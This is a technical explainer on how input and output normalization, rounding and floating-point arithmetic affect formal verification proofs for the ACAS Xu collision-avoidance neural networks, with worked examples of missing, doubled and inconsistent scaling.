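A small safety margin solves the problem. If the writer specifies 1,499 to 1,801 feet instead of 1,500 to 1,800, each bound in the query moves by less than 0.00002, and a proof covers the intended distances even with the shortened offset. However, the verifier might find a counterexample in the extra foot on either side. A margin this small can't make up for a wrong divisor, which can move a bound by hundreds of feet.

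### Rounding the bounds

Even with exact constants, most normalized bounds have infinitely many decimal places and must be rounded. For a proof, the query has to contain the whole image of the intended region. Outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, ensures this. Rounding to the nearest value moves a bound inward about half the time, which excludes part of the region.

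Property 3's limit on the heading of the intruder, at least 3.10 radians, shows how this works. The exact bound in network units is 3.10 / 2π = 0.49338032358…

| How the bound is written | Value in the query | Heading it stands for | Covers every heading from 3.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four decimals, nearest | 0.4934 | 3.100124 | no |
| Four decimals, rounded down | 0.4933 | 3.099495 | yes |
| Six decimals, nearest | 0.493380 | 3.099998 | yes |
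| 32-bit, nearest | 0.49338033795 | 3.10000009 | no |
| 32-bit, rounded down | 0.49338030815 | 3.09999990 | yes |

The last two rows concern 32-bit floating-point numbers, which neural network software commonly uses to store values. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁵ apart, or about 0.00000003. The exact bound lies between two of them, slightly closer to the upper one, so rounding to the nearest one raises the bound and cuts off a sliver of the region. Rounding to six decimal places is less precise but safe here, because it lowers the bound.

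The deployed system also rounds, which can make even the exact bound too high. A system that uses 32-bit arithmetic stores 3.10 as about 3.0999999046 and 2π as about 6.2831854820. Dividing them gives 0.49338030815, which is less than the exact bound of 0.49338032358. A query that started at the exact bound would therefore exclude the number the network receives for a heading of 3.10, while the query with the 32-bit bound rounded down includes it. The normalization map in the correctness condition is the one the machine computes, including its rounding.

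Rounding can shift or empty a region that fixes an input at a single value. Suppose a requirement fixes the ownship's speed at 700 feet per second, which is 50 / 1,100 = 0.04545454… in network units. Rounding both bounds to the nearest six decimals gives 0.045455, so the query covers only a speed of 700.0005. Rounding inwards gives a lower bound of 0.045455 and an upper bound of 0.045454, which no number satisfies, so the property holds vacuously. Rounding outwards gives a narrow interval that contains the right speed. Property 4 avoids the issue because it fixes the heading at 0, which every format represents exactly.

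Anyone searching for counterexamples should round inwards instead, or check that each result doesn't lie in the strip that outward rounding adds.

A related problem led the verification competition to require in 2026 that counterexample inputs meet the bounds exactly. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the bounds by a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem, because one verifier could prove the original property while another found a counterexample only in the widened region, and both answers would count as correct. Under the correct bounds for property 3, the Vehicle tutorial's counterexample would fail on two inputs. Its heading is 0.493380, and its ownship speed is 0.275, below the minimum of 0.3.

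### π cut short

Katz and colleagues write π as 3.141592 in properties 5 to 10, which is about 0.00000065 too small. Property 7 is meant to cover intruders in every direction, but its angle limits of −3.141592 and 3.141592 leave out a thin wedge directly behind the ownship. At 60,760 feet, the greatest distance in the networks' input range, the wedge is just under an inch wide.

The two edges of the wedge are almost the same direction, but in network units they lie at opposite ends of the axis, near −0.5 and 0.5. The network may give quite different scores at the two ends, so good behaviour on either side of the wedge is weaker evidence about behaviour inside it than it would be for a gap elsewhere on the axis. DNNV's version of property 3 instead uses an upper limit of 3.141593, which is slightly more than π and so excludes no angles just below π.

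In the Vehicle tutorial, the shortened π appears both as the largest heading and in the divisor, 6.283184. At the upper end the two errors cancel, since 3.141592 / 6.283184 is exactly 0.5. At the lower end only the divisor is wrong, so before any further rounding the limit of 3.10 becomes 0.4933804262 instead of 0.4933803236, and the region starts about 0.00000064 radians late. This is about seven times the loss from rounding to the nearest 32-bit number, but tiny compared with the error in the ownship's speed.

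### Proofs over real numbers and networks in floating point

Most verifiers model a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network computes with limited precision. Rounding can cause errors in both the verifier and the network.

Rounding error in the verifier's own arithmetic is the older concern. Katz and colleagues ran their verifier in 64-bit floating point because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The verifier measured its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps of its central operation and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. They wrote that this increased their confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness, the requirement that every property the verifier proves is true.

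A verifier can avoid all such errors and still prove a property that fails in deployment. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact real arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as a particular machine runs it. In one of their examples, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the format can't hold 2²⁴ + 1, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They also show that the order of operations matters. With 64-bit numbers and downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

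Neural networks mostly compute long sums, and parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order from one run to the next. The same network file can therefore return slightly different outputs on different machines, or even on the same machine. Szász and colleagues point out that verifying with exact arithmetic doesn't help, since the deployed network doesn't use it.

To show how bad the discrepancy can get, they also constructed networks with hidden components that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change the network's behaviour in a chosen environment, for example by swapping its classes. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks correctly. Because they planted the fault deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks such as ACAS Xu's behave like this. For a network that nobody has tampered with, the realistic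 worry is a property that holds by such a narrow margin that rounding changes the result.

The competition's rules reflect that worry. If a counterexample's output in the organisers' fixed software environment violates the condition only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the verifier receives full points, but the result can't be used against another verifier that claims a proof. For ACAS Xu, 0.0001 in network units is about 0.04 on the original scale of the scores. Ladner and colleagues concede that the organisers' run also uses finite precision, so a borderline case could give a different result on another system.

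One alternative is to verify the network as a program, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such problems. The most successful, CBMC, answered 375 correctly in its best configuration, but also reported 69 violations that did not exist. In one configuration, ESBMC solved 162 problems without making any mistakes, and mostly ran out of time or memory on the others. PeSCo declared 10 to 27 false properties true, depending on which model of the mathematical functions it used. This approach checks the computation the network actually performs, but the tools are still far slower and less reliable than specialised verifiers are on real-number networks.

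Researchers are still working on narrower guarantees. For example, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) concerns proofs that small input changes leave a decision unchanged. Szász and colleagues also mention the option of changing the deployed network instead of the verifier. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of decimal places, makes it possible to bound the rounding error, and a verifier can include that bound in its proof.

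## Scaling that is built in, missing or applied twice

Physical inputs must be normalized exactly once before they reach the network's original first layer. The network file can contain this step, or the surrounding code can apply it. If neither does, or if both do, a proof can concern encounters that no aircraft could fly, even when every normalization constant is correct.

### Two versions of the same networks

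MathWorks's 2026 documentation describes two versions of the ACAS Xu networks. The version in its examples takes inputs in feet, radians and feet per second, which need no rescaling. The competition's version takes and returns normalized values. Both have the same architecture and take five input numbers, so a program that checks only the input's shape accepts either version.

The file names don't indicate which units a network uses. One of MathWorks' physical-unit files is called ACASXU_run2a_3_2_batch_2000.onnx. The repository of Katz and colleagues contains ACASXU_run2a_5_9_batch_2000.nnet, whose weights are meant for inputs in network units. The two digits after "run2a" identify the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation. When MathWorks' script converts a network to the competition's units for property 6, it saves the result as phi6_previousAdvisory_1_tau_1.onnx,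 which doesn't give the units either.

The property file can't be used to tell the versions apart either, because VNN-LIB 2.0 declares only the type and shape of each input and output, not its unit. Roy and colleagues deliberately kept the declaration independent of any particular ONNX file, so that users don't have to rewrite a query after re-exporting a model. But a new export may also change the units, and the old query would still run.

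### Folding the map into the weights

Folding rewrites a network's first and last layers so that the network accepts and returns values in physical units. The normalized input is z = diag(1/s)·(x − μ), where x is the vector of five physical inputs, μ contains their offsets, s contains their divisors, and diag(1/s) is the diagonal matrix of the divisors' reciprocals.

The original first layer computes W·z + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Substituting for z gives

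W·diag(1/s)·(x − μ) + b = [W·diag(1/s)]·x + [b − W·diag(1/s)·μ]

The right-hand side is again a matrix times the input plus a constant, so an ordinary layer can compute it with weights W·diag(1/s) and bias b − W·diag(1/s)·μ. The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so none before the last needs to change.

If the last layer computes V·h + c from the preceding layer's values h, the score on the original scale is

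373.94992 × (V·h + c) + 7.5189

Folding therefore multiplies both V and c by 373.94992 and then adds 7.5189 to each bias.

A network with one neuron is enough to check this. Suppose its only input is the ownship's speed, with offset 650 and divisor 1,100. The neuron has weight 2.2 and bias 0.1, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output layer has weight 2 and bias −0.5. Folding changes the four numbers as follows:

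| Number | Before folding | After folding |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 2.2 | 2.2 / 1,100 = 0.002 |
| First bias | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.002 × 650 = −1.2 |
| Last weight | 2 | 2 × 373.94992 = 747.89984 |
| Last bias | −0.5 | −0.5 × 373.94992 + 7.5189 = −179.45606 |

At 980 feet per second, the normalized speed is 0.3. The original neuron computes 2.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.76, and the output is 2 × 0.76 − 0.5 = 1.02, which converts to a score of about 388.95. The folded neuron computes 0.002 × 980 − 1.2 = 0.76, and its output layer gives 747.89984 × 0.76 − 179.45606 ≈ 388.95 directly.

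The new first bias has to use the folded weight, 0.002. With the old weight of 2.2, it would be 0.1 − 2.2 × 650 = −1,429.9, and the neuron would return zero at any speed an aircraft can fly. The reverse conversion also needs the folded weight. MathWorks' function renormalizeNetwork, which turns physical-unit networks into the competition's version, keeps a copy of the folded weights and uses it to restore the bias. Here that gives −1.2 + 0.002 × 650 = 0.1, the original bias.

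### A setting that is off by default

The Python package pycasx includes a converter from .nnet to ONNX, adapted from Stanford's code for the .nnet format. Its option normalize_network folds the normalization into the weights and biases, but is False by default. The ONNX network then takes inputs in network units, and the user needs the offsets and divisors from the .nnet header to compute them. The prover Marabou has a similar option for reading .nnet files, called normalize, which is also off by default. When it is off, properties must already incorporate the normalization, according to Marabou's documentation.

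The names of these options are easy to misread. Setting normalize_network to True produces a network that takes unnormalized inputs, while MathWorks' renormalizeNetwork produces one whose inputs need to be normalized first.

According to NNet, the documentation of the .nnet format, users should normalize new inputs with the offsets and divisors in the file's header. If normalization is folded into the network but the saved file keeps the old constants, a program that follows this instruction will scale the inputs twice. The new header should list an offset of 0 and a divisor of 1 for every input and for the outputs.

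MathWorks' script for property 6 has to keep the network and the bounds in step. Three consecutive lines convert the network, the lower bounds and the upper bounds to network units. The property covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and headings from −π to −π + 0.005 radians, and leaving out part of the conversion would have these effects:

| Conversion left out | Result |
|---|---|
| Network | scaling applied twice |
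| Both sets of bounds | scaling missing |
| Lower bounds only | distance from 12,000 to 0.7004, so the region is empty |
| Upper bounds only | heading from −0.5 to −3.137, so the region is empty |

With all three lines in place, the script proves property 6, as MathWorks did separately on the physical-unit version. Converting the network was necessary because the script takes its verifier settings from a configuration for the competition's networks, and such settings can depend on the units. For instance, a verifier that always bisects the widest input would halve a range of 60,760 feet about 13 times before splitting an angle with a range of 2π.

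### When scaling is missing

Suppose someone copies the limits of property 3 straight from the requirement and runs the query on the competition's version. The network's weights fit network units, so the lower limit on the distance stands for

1,500 × 60,261 + 19,791.091 ≈ 90.4 million feet

That is about 17,100 miles, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. The other limits change too:

| Input | Limits in the requirement | Situation the query covers |
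|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 90.4 to 108.5 million ft |
| Angle to intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −0.377 to 0.377 rad |
| Heading of intruder | 3.10 to π rad | 19.48 to 19.74 rad |
| Speed of ownship | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 1,078,650 to 1,320,650 ft/s |
| Speed of intruder | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 1,152,600 to 1,440,600 ft/s |

The network still returns five scores, because its layers can multiply and add numbers of any size. A verifier can also return a proof or a counterexample, but neither shows whether the network meets the requirement.

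As in the Vehicle tutorial, a counterexample from this query could look right. For example, a distance of 1,650 and an ownship speed of 1,000 would fit the requirement as written, but on the network's scale that distance means the intruder is 99 million feet away.

### When scaling is applied twice

The opposite mistake is to give normalized inputs to a folded network, which normalizes them again as if they were in physical units. Distances from 0 to 60,760 feet become values between −0.3284 and 0.6799, which the network processes as feet. An intruder 60,760 feet away is therefore handled as if it were about eight inches away, and one at zero distance as if it were at about minus four inches. Ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second are likewise reduced to between −0.5 and 0.5 feet per second.

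The folded first layer normalizes these numbers again. Every distance then falls between −0.32843 and −0.32841 on the scale that the original weights were trained on, so the network can barely distinguish an intruder at 500 feet from one at 60,000. The angles keep more of their variation, but the network treats an intruder directly behind the ownship, at π radians, as if it were only half a radian (29 degrees) off the ownship's nose.

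Double scaling divides the volume of any input region by about 3.1 trillion, the product of the five divisors. A smaller region is usually easier to verify, so this mistake could make a hard property quick to prove. Property 7, for example, covers the networks' entire input range. When Alberti and colleagues ran it in network units through four verifier interfaces, three timed out, and nnenum took 119 seconds to find a counterexample. With double scaling, the property would cover only aircraft less than a foot apart and almost stationary, and the real counterexample could easily lie outside that region.

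The mistake can also occur after a correct verification. Suppose a team proves a property in feet on the folded network, then installs that network in a program like the one Sheikhi and Bak describe, which normalizes the inputs before running the network. The proof still holds for the network, but in flight the inputs are scaled twice. The team would have to remove the program's normalization step or verify that step and the network together.

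### Empty premises

Queries often include the legal range of each input as well as the limits from the requirement. In Alberti and colleagues' specification of property 1, for example, one premise requires a valid input and another requires the intruder to be distant and slow. Both premises use physical units. If their units differed from each other, they could be contradictory.

Take property 1 and suppose that the writer adds the legal range in network units but forgets to translate the requirement:

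| Input | Untranslated limit | Legal range in network units | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | at least 55,947.691 | −0.3284 to 0.6799 | nothing |
| Speed of ownship | at least 1,145 | −0.5 to 0.5 | nothing |
| Speed of intruder | at most 60 | −0.5 to 0.5 | the whole legal range |

No number is both at least 1,145 and at most 0.5, so no input satisfies the premise and the property is vacuous. The verifier would report it as proved for any network.

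The effect on the intruder's speed is less obvious. The untranslated upper limit of 60 is far above the legal range, so it excludes no speeds. If it were the requirement's only limit, the query would cover fast intruders as well as slow ones.

Mixing the units the other way round also makes the premise impossible to satisfy. If a writer combines bounds translated into network units with limits in feet per second, the ownship's speed must lie both between 0.45 and 0.5 and between 100 and 1,200. This would make all ten ACAS Xu properties vacuous, because a legal ownship speed is at most 0.5 in network units and at least 100 in feet per second.

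A program might instead clip each bound to the legal range. The lower limit of 1,145 then becomes 0.5, and the distance limit becomes 0.6799. The premise now covers only inputs with the ownship at exactly 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at about 60,760 feet, with no effective limit on the intruder's speed, so a proof would establish almost nothing about property 1.

### A test for vacuous properties

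In formal verification, a specification passes vacuously when nothing ever satisfies its premise. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described this problem in 2001, and commercial model checkers now routinely check for it. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is satisfied by a system that never sends a request.

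*LASA* also quotes a general test for whether part of a specification matters, which is to replace that part first with "true" and then with "false" and see whether the answer changes. In property 1, the part to test is the condition that the COC score is at most 1,500. Replacing it with "true" makes the property hold automatically, while "false" makes every input in the region a counterexample, so the property can hold only if the region is empty.

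One can test for a vacuous proof by asking the verifier for any input that satisfies the premise. In a VNN-LIB file, this means deleting the output constraints and keeping the input constraints, which the grammar of Roy and colleagues permits. The answer should be SAT. If it is UNSAT, no input satisfies the premise and the earlier proof was vacuous. If a tool requires an output constraint, one can ask for a COC score above minus one billion, which every network in the benchmark should give on legal inputs.

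When the input constraints form a box, a short program can check without a solver that the largest lower bound on each input does not exceed the smallest upper bound. This also catches the earlier cases in which a negative divisor or inward rounding left a lower bound above the upper one.

The tester should also check the input that the test returns. For the correct query for property 1, it might be (0.64, 0, 0, 0.475, −0.475). With the constants from the network file, this represents an intruder 58,358 feet away flying at 30 feet per second and an ownship flying at 1,172.5 feet per second, which fits the requirement. A query with missing scaling and no legal range would also return SAT, but its input would represent an intruder billions of feet away. Clipped bounds are harder to spot because the returned encounter can be valid and lie at the edge of the intended region. To detect them, the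 tester can request a second input from the middle of that region, such as one with an ownship speed of 1,170 feet per second.

### Recorded cases and measured effects

Few published reports describe a neural network proof that was wrong because scaling was missing or applied twice. This is weak evidence that the mistake is rare, because a vacuous proof looks the same as any other. The annual competition might not reveal the mistake either. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists the answer and each tool's running time for individual ACAS Xu instances, which helps to expose a tool that disagrees with the rest, but all the tools could correctly answer UNSAT to a vacuous query. The benchmark's description in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) covers the networks, properties and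 time limit but does not mention the units of the inputs.

The best-documented related case comes from Alberti and colleagues. Instead of changing the weights, their platform CAISAR adds the normalization to the ONNX file as extra operations. They ran all ten properties in network units and again with these operations built in:

- nnenum gave the same answer on seven properties and crashed on the other three because of a known bug in its ONNX reader.
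- PyRAT proved six properties in network units but only two with the extra operations, and timed out on the rest.
- Marabou couldn't run the modified files at all because it lacks one of the operations.
- Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9, which should have none.

The team traced the last problem to an inconsistency between Marabou and its Python interface, not to wrong constants or double scaling, and reported it to the developers. The case shows that building the map into the file can trigger faults in a verifier, and that running several verifiers on the same file can reveal them.

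Converting a model between formats can also change what it computes. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 issues reported for the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters to ONNX and found that 33 per cent of the failures involved semantically incorrect models. That figure includes every kind of incorrect model, so the rate of scaling errors can't be determined from it.

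Users who deploy image networks also have to work out whether the model already scales its inputs. On the forum of the chipmaker Hailo, the thread *ONNX model starts with Mul, Add, Mul operations* concerns a model into which Keras had automatically built normalization. The user considered skipping these operations and adding Hailo's normalization layer instead. Adding the layer without skipping the operations would scale the images twice. In another thread, *How to include Normalize (mean/std) preprocessing during ONNX to HEF conversion?*, a respondent warns that once the converted model includes normalization, the sample images used to calibrate it should not be normalized beforehand.

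Runtimes can add their own scaling step. According to *Normalization*, a page in the documentation for OpenMV's programmable camera, the software automatically rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 when an image goes to a network with floating-point inputs. It passes arrays through unchanged, and it ignores the user's scaling settings for networks with 8-bit integer inputs. If a floating-point network also divided its inputs by 255, the two steps together would reduce an image's pixel values to between 0 and about 0.004.

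*ML-EXray* (2021) measured the effect of such errors by running image classifiers in Android apps on standard test images and introducing one preprocessing error at a time. Scaling pixels to the range 0 to 1 for a model that expected −1 to 1 reduced accuracy by up to 20 per cent. The wrong order of colour channels reduced it by 7 to 19 per cent, and a different resizing method by 1 to 3 per cent. For object detectors, the wrong channel order or scaling lowered average precision by at most 4 per cent.

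The scaling error in that experiment is milder than those in ACAS Xu. It halves the contrast and turns black pixels mid-grey, but the picture stays recognizable, so an app can keep working well enough that nobody notices. The experiment's software detects the error by comparing the app's preprocessed input with that of a correct reference program. This check takes four lines of code with the software's library and 25 without it.

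Robots have the same problem when software converts a network's normalized output into physical movement. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) reports that replacing the conversion constants with plausible ones from a related dataset can turn success at a task into failure, or the reverse, even when the network's weights and normalized outputs are unchanged. It proposes treating the constants as part of the robot's control policy and checking them before deployment.

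## Output thresholds and the order of scores

Property 3 compares the COC score with the other four scores, while property 1 compares it with the number 1,500. When a network returns rescaled scores, only the 1,500 needs converting. Of the ten properties Katz and colleagues list, only property 1 has a number in its output condition. The other nine concern which advisory has the lowest or highest score, and rescaling doesn't change that.

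### Why the order survives

Let s_i be the original score of advisory i and y_i the network's output for it. All five outputs share one offset o and one divisor d, so

y_i = (s_i − o) / d

Subtracting the same equation for another advisory j gives

y_i − y_j = (s_i − s_j) / d

Subtracting one score from another cancels the offset. Because d is positive, s_i − s_j and y_i − y_j have the same sign, so s_i < s_j exactly when y_i < y_j, and equal scores stay equal. The advisory with the lowest original score therefore also has the lowest output.

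The argument holds for any constants, as long as they are shared and the divisor is positive. Someone with the wrong output constants could therefore still write the output conditions of properties 2 to 10 correctly. The Vehicle tutorial normalizes only the inputs for property 3, and leaves property 1 as a harder exercise because its output is also in different units from the problem.

A required margin between two scores depends on the scale but not the offset, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If strong right had to beat every other advisory by at least 10 points, the margin in network units would be 10 / 373.94992 ≈ 0.0267. Subtracting the offset first, as for a single score, would give about 0.0066, which corresponds to a margin of only 2.5 points.

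Julian and colleagues explain that because sensors are imperfect, the full system considers several possible states of the encounter, weights them by probability and adds up each advisory's weighted scores. Converting these totals to network units applies the same offset and divisor to each one, so their order also stays the same.

Adding a number in the wrong units to one score can change the order of the scores. Julian and colleagues describe a penalty on COC that stops the system from ending an alert too early. The penalty created sharp jumps in the score table, which the networks reproduced badly, so the team removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the network's output instead. Far from the intruder, it changes the COC score by roughly 15 points or more. With the benchmark's divisor, 15 points are about 0.04 in network units. A program that applied 15 directly to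 a rescaled score would in effect apply a penalty of about 5,600 points.

Specifications of property 3 can also differ on ties. In CAISAR's code, COC counts as lowest even if it ties for the lowest score, so a tie violates the property. In Vehicle's code, COC counts as lowest only if its score is strictly lower than all the others, so a tie satisfies the property. This difference does not depend on which units the scores are in.

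### Translating the threshold of 1,500

For property 1, the threshold goes through the same map as the scores:

(1,500 − 7.5189) / 373.94992 ≈ 3.9911

CAISAR's query uses this value. A later version of CAISAR's specification converts the network's output back to the original scale and compares it directly with 1,500, so the number from the requirement stays visible in the file.

If the writer leaves 1,500 untranslated, the condition permits an original score of up to

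1,500 × 373.94992 + 7.5189 ≈ 560,932

This is far beyond any score the networks were trained on. Rescaling to zero mean and unit range put every training score between −1 and 1. If the constants in the network files come from that step, no training score was above about 381 before rescaling. The correct threshold of 3.9911 is nearly four times the largest possible training value, so even when translated properly, property 1 rules out only COC scores well outside the range of the table. A proof with a threshold of 1,500 in network units would rule out almost nothing.

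The effect of a mismatch depends on which version of the network the query uses:

| Threshold in the query | Scores the network returns | Original score it stands for | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9911 | network units | 1,500 | correct |
| 1,500 | network units | 560,932 | a proof says very little |
| 1,500 | original scale | 1,500 | correct |
| 3.9911 | original scale | 3.99 | a proof transfers, but a counterexample may be spurious |

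Rounding can safely enlarge an input region, but it must not loosen an output condition, so an upper limit on a score should be rounded down. For a limit of 1,500, a threshold of 3.9911 allows scores up to about 1,499.99, whereas 3.9912 allows them up to about 1,500.03.

Converting the threshold in the query back to the original scale reveals whether it was left untranslated. The test for vacuous properties misses this error because ordinary encounters still satisfy the premise.

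### When each output has its own constants

Many data-preparation programs rescale every column of a table separately. If a developer did this to the scores, each advisory would get its own offset and divisor, and the order could change. Suppose that COC has a divisor of 400 and weak left a divisor of 100, both with an offset of zero:

| Advisory | Original score | Divisor | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
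| COC | 40 | 400 | 0.1 |
| Weak left | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |

Weak left has the lower original score, but COC has the lower output. A query that compared the outputs directly would report a violation of "COC must not have the lowest score", even though the original scores satisfy it. Different offsets can also reverse the order. With a divisor of 100 for both scores and an offset of 30 for COC alone, the outputs are again 0.1 for COC and 0.2 for weak left.

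The correct comparison converts each output first. COC is lower than weak left when

d_COC·y_COC + o_COC < d_WL·y_WL + o_WL

In the first example, this is 400·y_COC < 100·y_WL. The deployed program has to make the same conversion before it picks an advisory. If it picks the lowest raw output instead, a query that compares raw outputs describes its behaviour correctly, but the system gives the wrong advice.

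Small distortions would matter in practice, because Julian and colleagues found that the best and second-best advisories have similar scores in many states. A network they trained with ordinary squared error reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turning advisories. A loss function that penalized errors more heavily when they could change the order of the scores raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent.

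### When the best score is the highest

The proof of order preservation also required a positive divisor. Multiplying all scores by −1 reverses every comparison, so if a ≤ b, then −a ≥ −b. This matters because the literature uses both directions. The lowest score is best in the benchmark of Katz and colleagues, but the highest is best in the score table that Julian and colleagues describe. The highest score is also best in VerticalCAS, a related system for climbing and descending that *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes among its benchmarks.

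MathWorks multiplies the last layer of each ACAS Xu network by −1, because its standard functions pick the class with the highest score. The output conditions change accordingly:

| Property | Original condition | Condition after the sign change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC score at most 1,500 | COC score at least −1,500 |
| 2 | COC not highest | COC not lowest |
| 3 and 4 | COC not lowest | COC not highest |
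| 5 | strong right lowest | strong right highest |
| 6 and 10 | COC lowest | COC highest |
| 7 | neither strong turn lowest | neither strong turn highest |
| 8 | COC or weak left lowest | COC or weak left highest |
| 9 | strong left lowest | strong left highest |

Forgetting to change a condition can be worse than using a wrong constant. If property 3 still required the COC score to be "not lowest" after the sign change, it would only prevent COC from being the worst advisory. A network could then pass while advising COC with an intruder coming straight at the ownship. If property 1 still required "at most 1,500", it would limit how good the COC score can be but not how bad.

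Solver settings may need to change as well. When MathWorks adapts a published configuration for the verifier α,β-CROWN, it changes one option from "max" to "min" for this reason.

The sign change and the rescaling also have to happen in a known order. If one takes the competition's network and reverses its outputs, the threshold for property 1 becomes −3.9911. Applying the usual formula to −1,500 gives a different number:

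(−1,500 − 7.5189) / 373.94992 ≈ −4.0313

On the reversed competition network, a threshold of −4.0313 would allow original scores up to about 1,515, which is too high by twice the offset. That threshold would be correct for the network that MathWorks' α,β-CROWN script produces. The script starts from a network whose scores already have the opposite sign, then subtracts 7.5189 and divides by 373.94992, so each output is about 0.04 lower than the exact negative of the competition's output. This shift has no effect on property 6, which the script checks, because that property only compares scores. Reusing the script for property 1 with a threshold of −3.9911 would check a limit of about 1,485.

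### The published proofs of property 1

MathWorks proved property 1 on all 45 networks, including the four on which the solver of Katz and colleagues had timed out in 2017.

Katz and colleagues searched for a violation by splitting on whether individual ReLUs were active, which took more than 1.5 million splits across the 41 proofs. MathWorks instead divides the input box into smaller boxes and tries to prove the property on each one, dividing again any box where the proof fails.

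MathWorks first turns the threshold into a comparison because its verification function can only check that one output is always the highest. An extra layer returns two values, the reversed COC score plus 1,500 and a constant zero. The first is higher exactly when the reversed score is above −1,500. The 1,500 is now a bias in the network instead of a limit in the property, but it still has to be on the same scale as the scores. It is correct here because these networks return scores on the original scale. For the competition's networks with reversed outputs, the bias would have to be 3.9911.

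Property 2 needs different added layers, so MathWorks multiplies the scores by −1 a second time to restore their original direction, in which the worst advisory has the highest score. The added layers then compute the highest of the four scores other than COC, using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and the verifier checks that this maximum always exceeds the COC score.

The 45 proofs also show that an untranslated threshold could easily go unnoticed. A COC score that never exceeds 1,500 never exceeds 560,932 either, so all 45 networks also satisfy the weaker condition. A verifier that solved every instance would return the same 45 answers whether or not the threshold had been translated.

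### Controllers whose output is a command

Some networks output a command for a machine, such as a torque or an acceleration, instead of a set of scores. Preserving order does not help here because the machine's response depends on the command's numerical value.

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verifying control systems, has several benchmarks of this kind. One is TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside. The command u is the angular acceleration of the weight. Sasaki and colleagues give two conversions from the network's output f(x):

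- u = f(x) − 10 for the first controller;
- u = 11 × f(x) for the other two.

A requirement that the command stay between −5 and 5 would therefore become 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 15 for the first controller and about −0.4545 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.4545 for the others.

An output of 10 should mean no acceleration, but without the shift it means an acceleration of 10. The weight's angular speed starts between 0.5 and 0.6 and must not exceed 2. If the first output were 10, the speed would pass that limit within 0.15 seconds, and the controller wouldn't act again until one second had passed. The missing factor of 11 could be harder to notice than the missing shift, because the weight's angle changes the cart's acceleration by at most 0.1.

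Tools handle the output conversion in different places. *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)*, an example in the documentation of the competing tool JuliaReach, declares it as a post-processing step separate from the network. In a spacecraft-docking benchmark, the network file already contains the conversion as linear layers. A benchmark with a simple car model subtracts 20 from each of the two outputs, which set the acceleration and the rate of turn.

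Descriptions of TORA differ on what the networks return before conversion. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the second and third controllers end in a tanh function, which gives values between −1 and 1 and commands between −11 and 11. In JuliaReach's description, one of them ends in a sigmoid, which gives values between 0 and 1 and therefore no negative commands. Both descriptions give the formula u = 11 × f(x), so anyone who needs the range of possible commands has to check the last layer in the network file.

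## What a perturbation radius means after rescaling

A collision-avoidance network should give the same advice when a sensor reading is slightly off. Researchers call this requirement local robustness. They pick a reference input and a perturbation radius, the largest input change under which the advice must stay the same. The verifier must cover every input within that radius.

According to Katz and colleagues, a network N is δ-locally robust at a point x₀ if every input x satisfies

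‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ implies N(x) = N(x₀)

N(x) is the network's decision, such as an ACAS Xu advisory. ‖·‖∞ is the maximum-change distance, the largest change in any single input. If one input changes by 0.02 and another by 0.05, the distance is 0.05. The points within δ of x₀ form a box that extends δ to either side of x₀ on every input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the same distance and gives sensor noise as one reason for wanting the guarantee.

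A radius is a difference between two inputs, so the offset cancels, as it does for a margin between two scores:

z − z₀ = (x − x₀) / divisor

To convert a physical tolerance into network units, one divides it by the normalization divisor without subtracting the offset. The reference point needs both the subtraction and the division.

### One radius, five tolerances

The ACAS Xu inputs have different divisors, so a radius of 0.01 in network units allows the distance to change by 603 feet, each angle by 3.6 degrees, the ownship's speed by 11 feet per second and the intruder's speed by 12 feet per second.

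Real sensors are unlikely to have errors in these proportions. Suppose that the distance is accurate to 100 feet, the angles to 1 degree and the speeds to 5 feet per second. No single radius in network units describes this box:

| Input | Sensor tolerance | In network units | What a radius of 0.00166 allows | What a radius of 0.00455 allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 ft | 0.00166 | 100 ft | 274 ft |
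| Each angle | 1° | 0.00278 | 0.6° | 1.6° |
| Speed of ownship | 5 ft/s | 0.00455 | 1.8 ft/s | 5 ft/s |
| Speed of intruder | 5 ft/s | 0.00417 | 2.0 ft/s | 5.5 ft/s |

The smaller radius leaves out most of the possible errors in angle and speed. The larger one covers every sensor error, so a proof for that radius would also hold for the sensor's actual errors, but a counterexample might involve a distance error that the sensor never produces.

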